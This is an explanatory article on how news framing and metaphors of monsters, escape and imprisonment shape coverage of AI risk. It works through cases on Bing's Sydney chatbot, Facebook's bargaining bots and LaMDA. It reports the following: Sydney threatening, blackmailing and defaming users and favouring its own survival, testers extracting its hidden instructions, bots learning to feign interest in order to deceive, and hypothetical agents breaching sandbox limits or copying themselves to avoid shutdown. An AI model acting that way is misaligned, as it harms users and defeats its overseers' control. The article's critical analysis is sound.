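# Monster, escape and imprisonment metaphors in news coverage of AI risk

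## How a news story frames an AI system

Journalists covering the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a computer program as a monster, a fugitive or a prisoner. They write that a chatbot longs to be free, that a test program broke out of the laboratory, or that a company lost control of its creature. They have written this way about Facebook's bargaining programs in 2017, Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, and the OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little direction) that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Linguists and communication researchers study this wording because it can imply claims about motive, blame and remedy that no one has reported as fact. Evidence about what a program did, how a reporter described it or what readers came to believe settles little about the other two.

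### Frames

Communication researchers' standard definition of framing comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This selection can promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Entman's example is American coverage of foreign news during the Cold War. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A single sentence can include several of these elements, and a text need not include all four.

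A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent of participants chose the certain option. When the psychologists described the same programs by the number of deaths, with 400 people dying under the certain option, only 22 percent chose it.

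*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) draws on a distinction between equivalence frames, which put logically identical information in different words, and emphasis frames, which highlight different parts of a story. Metaphors for AI incidents fall somewhere between the two. They often add a claim, usually about what the program wanted, while appearing only to describe the same event in livelier words.

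Some scholars find Entman's definition too loose to be useful. Graves-Sandriman keeps it but adds four criteria from earlier work. A frame must have identifiable language, occur commonly in journalism, differ clearly from other frames, and be visible to someone besides the researcher. The last criterion matters here because programmers routinely "kill" "child" processes and type "escape" characters, so an analyst looking for sinister language could find it in an ordinary software manual. Graves-Sandriman also lists places to look for frames, including word choice, metaphor, headlines, images and quotations.

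Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because salience depends partly on ideas that readers already hold. Experiments are needed to test whether metaphors change opinions about AI.

### Metaphor as a mapping

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson changed how researchers think about metaphor by treating it as a way of reasoning, where older theories had treated it as decoration. *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980) describes a metaphor as a partial mapping of one concept's structure onto another. *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1993) calls the concept that supplies the structure the source and the concept that receives it the target.

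Lakoff's main example is love as a journey. The lovers correspond to travelers, their relationship to a vehicle, and their shared goals to a destination. When one partner says "We're stuck", the other can infer their options from knowledge about travel. Travelers in a stalled vehicle can try to get it moving, stay in it and give up on arriving, or leave it. Each choice has a counterpart in the relationship.

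Lakoff and Johnson's book *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) discusses sentences in which inflation attacks the economy, robs savers and outwits economists. These sentences personify inflation, specifically as an adversary. This makes certain policies look natural, such as declaring war on inflation and calling for sacrifices. If people had pictured inflation as a patient or an unruly child, other policies would presumably have come to mind first.

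A metaphor always maps only part of one concept onto another. People talk about spending and wasting time, but time can't be refunded as money can. Lakoff and Johnson hold that each metaphor "hides more than it highlights", which is why people use several for any abstract concept.

Reporters mostly can't avoid metaphor when they write about AI, because the technical vocabulary is already metaphorical. Lakoff and Johnson point out that people treat all sorts of things as containers with an inside and an outside, including races, moods and clearings in a wood. Engineers test software in a restricted computing environment they call a sandbox, which is also a container of this kind. A reporter who writes that a program "got out of" its sandbox is extending the engineers' metaphor. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human, cites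 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning that phrases like "AI thinks" can mislead scientists as well as the public. It also reviews alternatives, including comparisons with tools, media or institutions. These comparisons hide things too, but they make it harder to imagine that the software feels resentment.

### Monster, fugitive, prisoner

The monster metaphor describes AI as a creature that is dangerous by nature or that turns on its maker. Its vocabulary includes "beast", "creature", "unleash" and "turn on", and very often the name Frankenstein. It casts the company as a reckless creator and the public as villagers in the creature's path. People in these stories can destroy the monster, disown it, or wish that no one had made it. In a milder version, someone tames it. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) follows the scholar Timothy Beal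 in tracing the word "monster" to Latin verbs meaning "to show" and "to warn", and argues that people desire the AI monster as well as fear it.

One ranking of AI metaphors places monsters above helpful assistants in human-likeness, though a monster might seem less human. Making Science Public's blog post *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* puts the calculator at the bottom of the scale, the intern and the tutor well up, and the golem, which unlike a calculator needs a will of its own, at the very top with the overlord.

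Escape metaphors describe an AI system as having left the place where it was held. It breaks out, gets loose, slips its leash or goes on the run. The program becomes a fugitive or an escaped animal, the test environment an enclosure, the company a keeper who left the gate open, and the public the people living nearby. In this framing, the obvious remedy is to recapture the AI and then build a higher fence. (Researchers who code news stories use a broader category, the runaway frame, for technology that slips from its makers' control.) The metaphor fits well when a program copies itself to an outside computer and keeps running there, because there is a copy to find and shut down. A program that only sends a message across a network hasn't moved, so the metaphor fits that case much less well.

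The word "rogue" often appears alongside the escape metaphor. In news stories it means that a system did something its operators did not intend, which may be true of an ordinary fault. In everyday English a rogue is a scoundrel, and people dispute how much of that sense readers take in. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, notes that once a loaded term becomes standard, a speaker who uses another risks sounding less credible. A reporter who writes "malfunctioning" when every competitor writes "rogue" may seem to be covering for the company.

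In the imprisonment metaphor, the AI is caged, chained, shackled or muzzled, or it longs to be free. The company is the jailer, and the public is either protected by the prison or an audience that might pity the prisoner. The metaphor can therefore suggest either freeing the AI or guarding it more closely. It also implies that someone existed before the imprisonment and wants to leave, so a writer who calls a chatbot's refusals a muzzle assumes there is a truer speaker underneath. A chatbot has no clear counterpart to that prisoner, because its developers use training to produce both its fluent conversation and many of its refusals.

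These metaphors can conflict. Portraying an AI system as a prisoner invites sympathy and raises the possibility of injustice, which portraying it as a monster does not. This fits Lakoff and Johnson's account, in which the metaphors for a single concept overlap in places and contradict each other elsewhere. For example, people talk about ideas both as plants and as money, which are inconsistent images. Writers about AI mix metaphors just as freely, and the image of a caged beast combines the monster with the prisoner.

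Unlike the monster and imprisonment metaphors, the escape metaphor supplies a plot but leaves the character unspecified. Readers want an escaped monster caught, but they may hope an escaped prisoner gets away. In Entman's terms, "AI escapes" defines a problem and implies a remedy but can leave out the moral judgment, which readers will base on whatever else they read about the AI in the story.

### Why Frankenstein

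In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein assembles a living creature from dead bodies and runs from it in horror. The creature, alone and rejected, eventually turns to murder. The novel gives journalists a familiar reference that combines an artificial being with a mind, a human maker and a disaster. Skidelsky (2023) observes that people have come to read it as a metaphor for the danger and folly of giving machines human-like intelligence. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) credits the novel with creating the mad scientist and with giving science fiction its role of warning about beings that might undo their makers.

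Films keep the name Frankenstein familiar, and many people who use the comparison have the films in mind. *Is Halloween a time for Frankenstein?* (2026), a column in The Mining Journal, a Michigan newspaper, opens with the writer's fondness for the movie, dates the book to 1810, and asks whether AI could be the "21st-Century version".

In the popular version of Frankenstein, the mistake is making the creature, which takes on a life of its own and, as Scientific American puts it, "goes on a murderous rampage". In a second reading, Frankenstein's mistake is abandoning the creature. The best-known statement of this reading is "Love Your Monsters", a 2012 essay by the French sociologist Bruno Latour, which The New Atlantis discusses. Latour holds that people should care for their technologies as they do their children. Greenbaum and Gerstein (2025) apply the same lesson to AI in *Can AI developers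 avoid Frankenstein's fateful mistake?*, an opinion piece for the Los Angeles Times: "don't walk away from what you create".

The novel supports both readings. Victor deserts the creature, and his dying advice is to avoid ambition, even in science. The neglect reading has its own drawback, since it replaces the monster with a child, which is still a being that neglect can wound. But it blames the maker for something different and so leads to a different remedy. In the popular story, the creature is dangerous and the maker was wrong to create it, so the remedy is to stop the work or destroy the creature. If the fault was neglect, the maker owes continuing supervision, which for an AI company would mean testing and monitoring after release.

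A reader therefore can't tell from a mention of Frankenstein which argument will follow, and sometimes both do. The headline of Patricca (2026), *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, calls for restraining a dangerous creature, but the column's opening lines blame Victor for walking away and add, "We are Victor now." The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted Greenbaum and Gerstein's piece a week after it first ran, under the new headline *Fight AI's Frankenstein fate*. The new headline left out the developers and their mistake and described the fate as the AI's.

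Pictures can also frame an AI system. In the TIME essay *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, Luzzi (2026) argues that Mary Shelley's 1818 novel can help people understand AI and deal with it. The magazine illustrated the essay with a still from James Whale's film *Frankenstein*. Shelley's creature is eloquent and reads Milton, while Whale's cannot speak, so the image shows readers the popular monster rather than the one in the novel.

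### One event, four headlines

An invented case helps show what each metaphor adds. A company is testing an AI program in a sandbox. The program has to repair some code, and the test rules allow it to connect to only one internal server. At 2:14 a.m. it connects to a public website and downloads a software library that the repair needs. This works because an employee forgot to turn on the block against outside traffic. The log shows eleven seconds of activity. The program finishes the repair and stops. In the morning an engineer reads the log, turns on the block and reports the lapse.

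Four newspapers might run these headlines:

- Neutral: *Test program made unapproved network connection, company says*
- Monster: *Tech firm's AI creation turns on its makers*
- Escape: *Rogue AI breaks out of lab and onto the internet*
- Imprisonment: *Caged AI reaches for freedom in dead of night*

The monster headline adds an attack and a victim, although nothing in the log was aimed at the company and no one was harmed. The program ran on the same machine throughout, and only an outgoing request and an incoming file crossed the boundary, but the escape headline will lead a reader to picture it loose on the internet. The word "rogue" also suggests defiance. The imprisonment headline is accurate about "the dead of night", but it implies that the program wanted to be free and presents a routine test restriction as a way of treating it.

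The neutral headline adds the least interpretation, but it still frames the event by making the program the subject and omitting the employee. Another editor could write *Company left test program's internet access open*, which contains no metaphor and fits the same log, but attributes the event to the company instead of the program.

Five entries are enough to compare stories like these across real incidents. The first is the recorded event, described as plainly as the logs, papers or statements allow. This description has to come from outside the news story, because Entman's four functions describe a text and can't be used to check its accuracy. The second entry is the reporter's verbs, and the third is the implied motive, which is the aim a reader must assume for those verbs to make sense. The fourth is who is held responsible, and the fifth is the implied remedy.

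For the invented case the recorded event is the same in every row, so the other four entries carry the differences.

| Headline | Verb | Implied motive | Who is held responsible | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | made (a connection) | none | the program, loosely; staff unmentioned | check the permissions |
| Monster | turns on | hostility | the creature, and the firm for making it | destroy or disown it |
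| Escape | breaks out | defiance, wish to get away | the fugitive, and careless keepers | recapture it, build stronger walls |
| Imprisonment | reaches for | longing for freedom | the jailers, or no one | free it or guard it more closely |

Responsibility is the hardest part of a news story's frame to identify. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who count the human actors as part of any AI system. They warn that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the people who drive the harm. English grammar makes this confusion easier. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson list sentences that name an object in place of its user, such as "The buses are on strike", which people understand to be about the drivers. But a reader of *AI steals passwords* can't tell whether thieves used a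 program or a program acted without instructions.

Motive needs care because the record sometimes contains evidence about it. Many AI systems write out reasoning as they work. If the program in the invented example had written in its log that the repair required a missing library, a reporter would have some grounds for saying that it aimed to finish the job. Suppose instead that the program had read a notice of its own shutdown, copied itself to an outside server and kept running there. "Breaks out" would then add much less to the facts than it does in the invented example, and a headline about an unapproved network connection would leave out most of the story.

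## Case report: the Bing chatbot that said it wanted to be free, 2023

On the evening of February 14, 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, began a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot used technology from OpenAI, and Microsoft had opened it to a limited group of testers a week earlier. Its messages to Roose included "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive", and later a declaration of love. The Times published Roose's column on February 16, along with a transcript of about 10,000 words. The transcript shows what Roose typed before each of the famous lines, whereas in most AI incidents outsiders depend on a company's account of what its program did.

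### What Roose asked, in order

Before Roose typed anything, the chatbot had processed a list of hidden instructions from Microsoft. Other testers had already got the chatbot to reveal the list and posted it online, and Microsoft had confirmed it was genuine. The instructions gave the chatbot's code name, Sydney, told it to keep the name and the rules confidential, and stated that its "action is limited to the chatbox". McGregor (2023) printed the instructions alongside the conversation in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, written for the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI.

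Roose first asked about the chatbot's code name and rules. When he asked whether it wished it could change any of its rules, it said no. He then asked it to imagine having one new ability, and it chose the ability to see images. When he asked what stressed it out, it began, "Not much stresses me out", then said that if it had to name something, it would be rude and manipulative users.

Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden and dark desires. He wrote that everyone has one and asked what the chatbot's was like. The chatbot summarized some web pages about Jung and said "I'm just a chat mode". It then added that it might have a shadow self after all, perhaps the part that wanted to see images or wished it could change its rules. Roose repeated those two wishes as examples of what a shadow self might want, and asked the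 chatbot to "tap into that feeling" and be "as unfiltered as possible".

Most of the lines that reached the headlines come from the next message. It opened with the disclaimer "this is not the real me. This is just an experiment" and continued, "If I have a shadow self, I think it would feel like this". It then listed complaints about the rules, the Bing team and being "stuck in this chatbox", followed by wishes to be free, to be alive and to "escape the chatbox". It ended by repeating that this was what a shadow self would feel and want. Every statement about freedom in the message was therefore part of a hypothetical that Roose had requested. The wishes to see images and to change the rules had appeared in the chatbot's previous reply, and Roose had repeated them in his request. The word "chatbox" comes from Microsoft's instructions.

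Roose praised the reply as "honest and vulnerable" and asked the chatbot to stay in its shadow self a little longer. When he asked whom it would most like to be, it answered that it would like to be a human. He then asked which destructive acts the shadow self might enjoy. A safety filter erased the first list, so he asked again, stressing that he meant a purely imaginary scenario, and got a second list that included hacking websites and scamming people. When he asked for the shadow self's "ultimate fantasy", the filter erased that answer as well. The transcript has only a bracketed summary of it, which mentions a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes. The chatbot then asked to change the subject. Roose asked it "as a friend" to keep going, and it called him "pushy or manipulative".

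The shadow-self hypothesis doesn't cover the chatbot's declaration of love, which came after about an hour. Roose had typed that he trusted and liked the chatbot. The reply included "You make me feel alive", this time without an "if", and an offer to tell him a secret. He asked for "something you've never told anyone". The answer was that the chatbot was really Sydney and was in love with him. Roose had invited a confession, though not a romantic one, and he spent much of the rest of the conversation trying to change the subject. He mentioned his wife, movies and programming languages, but the program kept producing messages that his marriage was unhappy and that he loved Sydney. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave ordinary advice about handles and tines, then returned to the subject of love.

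### What the column and the headlines kept

Roose's column was more careful than most of the stories other outlets based on it. He told readers that he had introduced the shadow self and deliberately pushed the program. He kept the "if" in front of the quotation about wanting to be free. He also pointed out that the chatbot could talk about hacking but had no way to do it, and he wrote that in the light of day he knew Sydney was not sentient. He left out the disclaimer about an experiment, the chatbot's earlier answer that it did not want to change any rules, and his request that it be as unfiltered as possible. He wrote that the love came "out of nowhere", which is fair about the romance but omits the secret he had asked to hear.

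Roose also used an imprisonment metaphor of his own in the column. He wrote that Sydney seemed to him like a moody teenager "trapped, against its will, inside a second-rate search engine". Fox News repeated the line, along with his admission that he knew how crazy it sounded.

Because Roose wrote in the first person, he became one of the story's two characters. He described himself as a rational man who had rolled his eyes when a Google engineer called the company's LaMDA chatbot sentient, and who now had trouble sleeping. When he retold the episode to The Ringer (2023), he began with the French onion soup he had cooked for his wife on Valentine's Day. Writing this way made it clear that he was not a detached observer, but it also presented him as someone things happened to, although he wrote every other message. He told The Ringer that he had seen screenshots of people testing what the chatbot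 would say and wanted to test its boundaries himself. In the column, he covers that prompting in a few clauses but describes his unease throughout. Telling the story as a disturbing encounter also required a second character, so he described Sydney as having moods, a secret and a plan for his marriage.

Shorter versions of the story left out that the chatbot had been answering a hypothetical question. TheBlaze's *'I want to be powerful'* quotes Roose's own tweet, in which he wrote that the AI "detailed dark and violent fantasies" without mentioning that he had asked for them. The Times put "I Want to Be Alive" in the headline of its transcript. The headline of Pringle's (2023) Fortune story, *‘I want to be alive 😈’*, said that Bing was telling "users" that it loved them and wanted to "escape the chatbox". The quotations all came from one user's conversation, and "wants" presented an answer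 about an imaginary self as a standing desire. Pringle did report the shadow-self question, about halfway through the story.

Fox went further, reporting in the headline listed by Google News that the bot had told a reporter it wanted to "steal nuclear codes" and create a "deadly virus". The quotation marks suggest the program's own words, but the filter had erased those words, and the phrases match the bracketed summary in the transcript. Fox's first paragraph presented stealing the codes, creating the virus and being alive as things the bot wanted, and its second paragraph mentioned the shadow self.

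Later in 2023, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reviewed the first six months of chatbot coverage. *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, listed the Times headline among several it considered hyperbolic. Jenna Burrell, research director at Data & Society, objected to reporters "attributing, thinking, knowing, writing, and innovating" to a tool, and the review gave the "be alive" story as its example. The Times was quoting the program, but reporters normally quote people who mean what they say, and quotation marks don't show readers that the program was answering a request to pretend.

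Others in the review discussed causes. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute described a hype cycle in which coverage splits between apocalypse and utopia before it settles down. The reporter Paris Martineau blamed shrinking newsrooms and the pursuit of web traffic, and proposed that style guides should forbid treating chatbots as human. Nick Diakopoulos, a communication scholar at Northwestern University, described a "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. Because the review's data measure how much news outlets published and its judgments about framing come from interviews, it is good evidence that specialists disliked such headlines but weak evidence of how common they were.

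### Hostile replies without a shadow self

Testers other than Roose got hostile messages from the chatbot without asking for a dark character, although one could reasonably conclude from his conversation alone that he asked for one and got it.

Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press (AP), questioned the chatbot about its past mistakes. It denied them, threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It also claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s and insulted his face and teeth. O'Brien's story, which NBC DFW ran as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, gives excerpts of the exchange, so the order of his prompts is harder to check than Roose's, but he reported that the defensive replies began after "just a handful of questions".

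That detail contradicts Microsoft's explanation. In its February 15 blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft attributed the trouble to chats of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and to its tendency to reflect the tone of the person typing. Microsoft added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people would never see it.

Five days after posting Sydney's instructions on Twitter, the German student Marvin von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, it listed his public details correctly and then described him as "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". The philosophy professor Seth Lazar recorded a message from the chatbot that read "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", which it then deleted. In a tweet that My Modern Met reproduced,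 Lazar joked that Sydney was threatening him for exposing its plans to Roose, so he had evidently brought Roose's story into the chat.

The behavior also predated the launch. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to a complaint a user in India posted on a Microsoft forum in November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot's replies in that complaint were already argumentative and insulting. Microsoft had been testing a prototype in India, although the AP could not establish how much the company knew about the hostility.

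AP's own wording also made the chatbot into a bad-tempered person. O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?* opens by warning readers what may happen "if you cross" the chatbot, and its headline describes Microsoft as trying to "tame" it. In a passage that Willison saved, an early version of the story noted that Microsoft declined to comment further but "Bing itself agreed to comment". The chatbot replied that it did not recall talking to the AP or comparing anyone to Hitler. O'Brien may have meant this partly as a joke, but the reply was worthless as testimony because the chatbot does not carry conversations over between sessions.

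### "Lobotomized"

On February 17, the day after Roose's column, Microsoft limited testers to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to start a new session with the earlier text cleared. Microsoft's post announcing the change, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, said that about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that the chatbot also stopped discussing itself.

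Users and reporters called this a lobotomy, after the operation in which surgeons cut connections in a patient's brain. Tangermann wrote in *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI*, for the technology site Futurism, that Microsoft had "officially 'lobotomized'" its AI, although the company had not used that word. A Reddit user wrote that "of course MS lobotomized her". Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* added other images, probably as a joke. It says that the bot's "masters have cracked the whip" and that Microsoft can "chain Bing up" and make it help with Skype calls.

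The word "lobotomized" implies that the chatbot had a mind and that Microsoft damaged it. Microsoft's notice describes a limit on conversation length and mentions no change to the underlying model. But some people who used the word were complaining, to each other and to Futurism's readers, that answers had become very short and that the chatbot was no longer much help with code. They meant, rudely, that a tool had got worse, and they may have had no view about Sydney's feelings.

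The slogan "Free Sydney" is similarly hard to interpret. PiunikaWeb (2023) described fans using the hashtag #FreeSydney to call for the new limits to be removed, including one who demanded freedom for Bing in capital letters. But a Change.org petition, *#FreeSydney* (2023), dates from February 15, two days before the cap and a day before Roose's column, so neither can have prompted it. It collected 1,661 signatures. The petition calls Sydney a "child like weirdo" and grants that Microsoft's decision to rein it in was understandable. It asks the company to preserve a version for the sake of "internet and AI history", which is closer to archiving Sydney than to freeing it.

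Some people took the prison metaphor literally. Ars Technica's *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* reported that readers had sent the site tips about people who believed they had found a way to help the chatbot "break free of its restrictions". The site judged that the chatbot had made it all up. Microsoft meanwhile raised the cap on chat turns in steps, and a couple of months later Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported a limit of 300 a day.

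### A role or a failure

McGregor explains the Roose conversation by comparing it to improvised comedy. Under the "Yes, and" rule, an actor accepts whatever a partner has just made up and adds to it. A chatbot does something similar when it extends a text with the words most likely to come next. Microsoft's instructions set up a cheerful search assistant. Roose then added a dark hidden self, and the filter added refusals, which the program treated as its own lines. As the conversation grew, Roose's contributions outweighed the others.

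On this account, an instruction is one more piece of text that affects the program's output. McGregor demonstrates this with ChatGPT. He told it never to use the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. He then typed "Shave and a haircut", the first half of a familiar musical joke, and it answered "two bits".

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea to talk of survival. In another exchange with von Hagen, the chatbot had reportedly written "I would probably choose my own" about a forced choice between his survival and its own. The paper argues that most characters in the training text are human, and humans want to live, so a program playing a human character will produce such lines. It acknowledges that it deals mainly with models before developers train them further on human feedback, and it cites evidence that such training can make a chatbot express more desire for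 self-preservation. This caveat matters here because Bing's chatbot was a finished product.

The role explanation accounts for the borrowed vocabulary, the sudden competence about rakes, and von Hagen's case, where the program had secrecy rules in its instructions and could search the web for the man who had published them. It also undercuts the novelist Mary Gaitskill's view that Roose had met the real Sydney behind a polite front. She wrote that the bot "completely dropped" its helpful act, but if McGregor is right, the helpful assistant and the shadow self were both roles.

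But McGregor claims that every reply in the transcript follows from the instructions, from earlier messages or from the statistics of human speech online, and it is hard to imagine a reply that the last of these wouldn't cover. The explanation also applies equally to all chatbots. ChatGPT continues text too, but the AP found it far less likely to insult anyone, because it usually declined or dodged. The difference must therefore come from something about the product that Microsoft released.

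Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made this case to the AP without appealing to what Sydney wanted. He argued that OpenAI had filtered ChatGPT reasonably well, so it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to have removed those guardrails. He called it disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone when the bot could defame people and suggest that users harm others. The Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi replied, in an NPR story that LAist published as *Microsoft's New AI Chatbot Has Been Saying Some 'Crazy And Unhinged Things'*, that these were "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers. A search engine that accuses a named reporter of murder has malfunctioned, even if this rarely happens. Mehdi may have been right that such failures were rare, but nobody outside Microsoft could tell, since the public saw only the exchanges that people chose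 to post.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, also treated the episode as a real failure, but he described it with a monster metaphor. He told TIME that such systems were "alien", with a smiley-face mask over a "massive underbelly of insanity". His main point doesn't depend on the metaphor. Engineers had not written this behavior into the program, did not intend it and could not fully explain it, and he expected later systems to be more capable.

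One account mostly explains where the chatbot's words came from, and the other mostly concerns who should have prevented them. McGregor accepts both. He warns against holding the chatbot responsible for its own actions and wants people to treat its output as intended by whoever moderates it. The accounts conflict when Microsoft uses the role explanation to make the failure look small, as it did with its remark about needing a lot of prompting. Roose's transcript supports that remark, but O'Brien's and von Hagen's exchanges count against it.

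The event recorded in the grid varies by row because reporters were describing a conversation with Roose, a different one with O'Brien, and a product update.

| Account | Recorded event | Verbs | Implied motive | Who is held responsible | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pringle, headline | answers about an imagined self, then a declaration of love, to one user | "telling", "wants" | love, longing to escape | the chatbot | confine it, or let it out |
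| Fox News, headline | the same conversation, including an erased answer | "tells", "wants" | malice as well as longing | the chatbot | confine it |
| O’Brien | insults and threats after questions about errors | "insult", "threaten", "tame" | spite toward critics | Microsoft, for rushing; the chatbot, for its temper | tame it |
| Tangermann, headline | a cap on turns, and refusals on some topics | "lobotomized" | rebellion | Microsoft, as surgeon | undo the operation |
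| McGregor | the conversation with Roose | "extend", "improvise" | none beyond continuing the scene | the company that moderates the output | controls on where such systems have power |

The verbs in these rows need different amounts of evidence. "Insult" and "threaten" describe what a message does to its reader, so O'Brien could establish both by quoting the text. "Wants" describes a state inside the program, which a quotation alone can't establish. A headline writer could have avoided that claim by including Roose's question: *Asked to imagine its dark side, Bing chatbot writes of wanting to be free*.

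## Case reports: Facebook's bargaining bots, LaMDA and Claude's blackmail test

Most of the quotations in the Sydney stories were accurate, but reporters misinterpreted them. Three other well-known AI stories also have a public technical record, and each contained a different kind of error. In 2017 newspapers falsely reported that Facebook had shut down a pair of chatbots in alarm because they had invented a language. In 2022 a Google engineer read a chatbot's messages about fear and loneliness and concluded that it was sentient, meaning able to feel. The messages were real, but they did not support that conclusion. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in most runs of one test. The finding was true, but many headline writers left out that it came from a test.

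### Facebook's bargaining bots, 2017

The Facebook story began with *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which describes programs trained to divide a handful of books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each program had its own hidden point values for the items, and both got zero if they failed to agree. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many rounds and is adjusted to make the choices that led to high scores more often.

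The score depended only on the deal. If both programs learned at once, nothing would keep them using English, and training would reinforce any string of words that led to a good deal. The researchers mention this in one sentence, saying they kept one program fixed because updating both "led to divergence from human language". They also trained the learning program on the human examples again after every four updates. They don't mention a shutdown, and the paper doesn't include the exchange between "Bob" and "Alice" that later became famous.

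The design magazine Co.Design made that exchange public on July 14, 2017, according to a timeline by the Indian fact-checkers BOOM that Newslaundry republished as *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017). Bob's messages included "I can can I I everything else", and Alice's repeated the words "to me" many times. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine that there had been "no reward to sticking to English language". He compared the repetition to a shorthand in which saying "the" five times means wanting five copies of an item. The magazine correctly reported that Facebook had decided to require plain English, and asked in its headline whether "we" should stop AI from inventing languages.

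About two weeks later, other sites began reporting that decision as an emergency. BOOM traced most of the Indian coverage to a wire service that had relied on Tech Times. Tech Times had linked to an Inquisitr story that reused the Bob and Alice lines from Co.Design. At the end of this chain, NDTV's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* reported that Facebook had acted because "things got out of hand", and that the bots' language "defied the provided codes". The bots had not defied any code, because none required them to use English. NDTV also placed the shutdown days after a public quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in late July. The paper describing the changed setup had come out in mid-June, so NDTV's timeline cannot be right.

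The monster metaphor appeared at the same time. The International Business Times asked, "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?", and Forbes called the bots a "creepy preview" of the future. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over.

Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. He also said, of the runs in which the bots drifted from English, "we stopped those experiments", so the headlines were partly true. But he argued that every AI researcher stops jobs on a machine, and nobody calls this shutting down AI. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, similarly told BOOM that reprogramming the bots probably did mean switching them off for a moment, and that "literalism is difficult" here. The headlines were wrong about the reason. The researchers stopped the runs because they wanted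 bots that could talk to people, and these bots were no longer useful for that.

The people who debunked the story disagreed about whether the bots had a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) called them "dumb bots" that were hardly speaking a language, but Lewis told Snopes that they had a simple language "in some sense". The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, began by admitting that linguists don't get to decide how other people use the word. Facebook itself said that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Facebook Project’s Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers*.

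Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, told The Register that corporate laboratories deserved some of the blame for this kind of coverage because they promoted their results aggressively. *Deal or No Deal?* is fairly restrained, but it does say that its agents "learnt to deceive", meaning that a program would feign interest in an item worth nothing to it, then concede the item as if making a sacrifice. Reporters who wanted a sinister verb had much better evidence for "deceive", since the paper prints a dialogue in which the trick works on a human.

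The corrections came quickly but didn't help much. On July 31, Batra posted that the coverage was "clickbaity and irresponsible". The same day, McKay (2017) explained in *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI* that Facebook had not panicked. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) dates the wave of British newspaper stories to Tuesday, August 1, a day after both. The Independent later added a note to *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017), explaining that the researchers abandoned the experiment because the programs were not doing the work required, not out of fear. The headline still includes the words "shut down".

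### LaMDA, 2022

Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI group, where he tested whether LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, would produce hate speech. He came to believe LaMDA was a person. On June 11, 2022, the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's profile of him, *The Google engineer who thinks the company’s AI has come to life*, and Lemoine posted a transcript of an "interview" with LaMDA as evidence.

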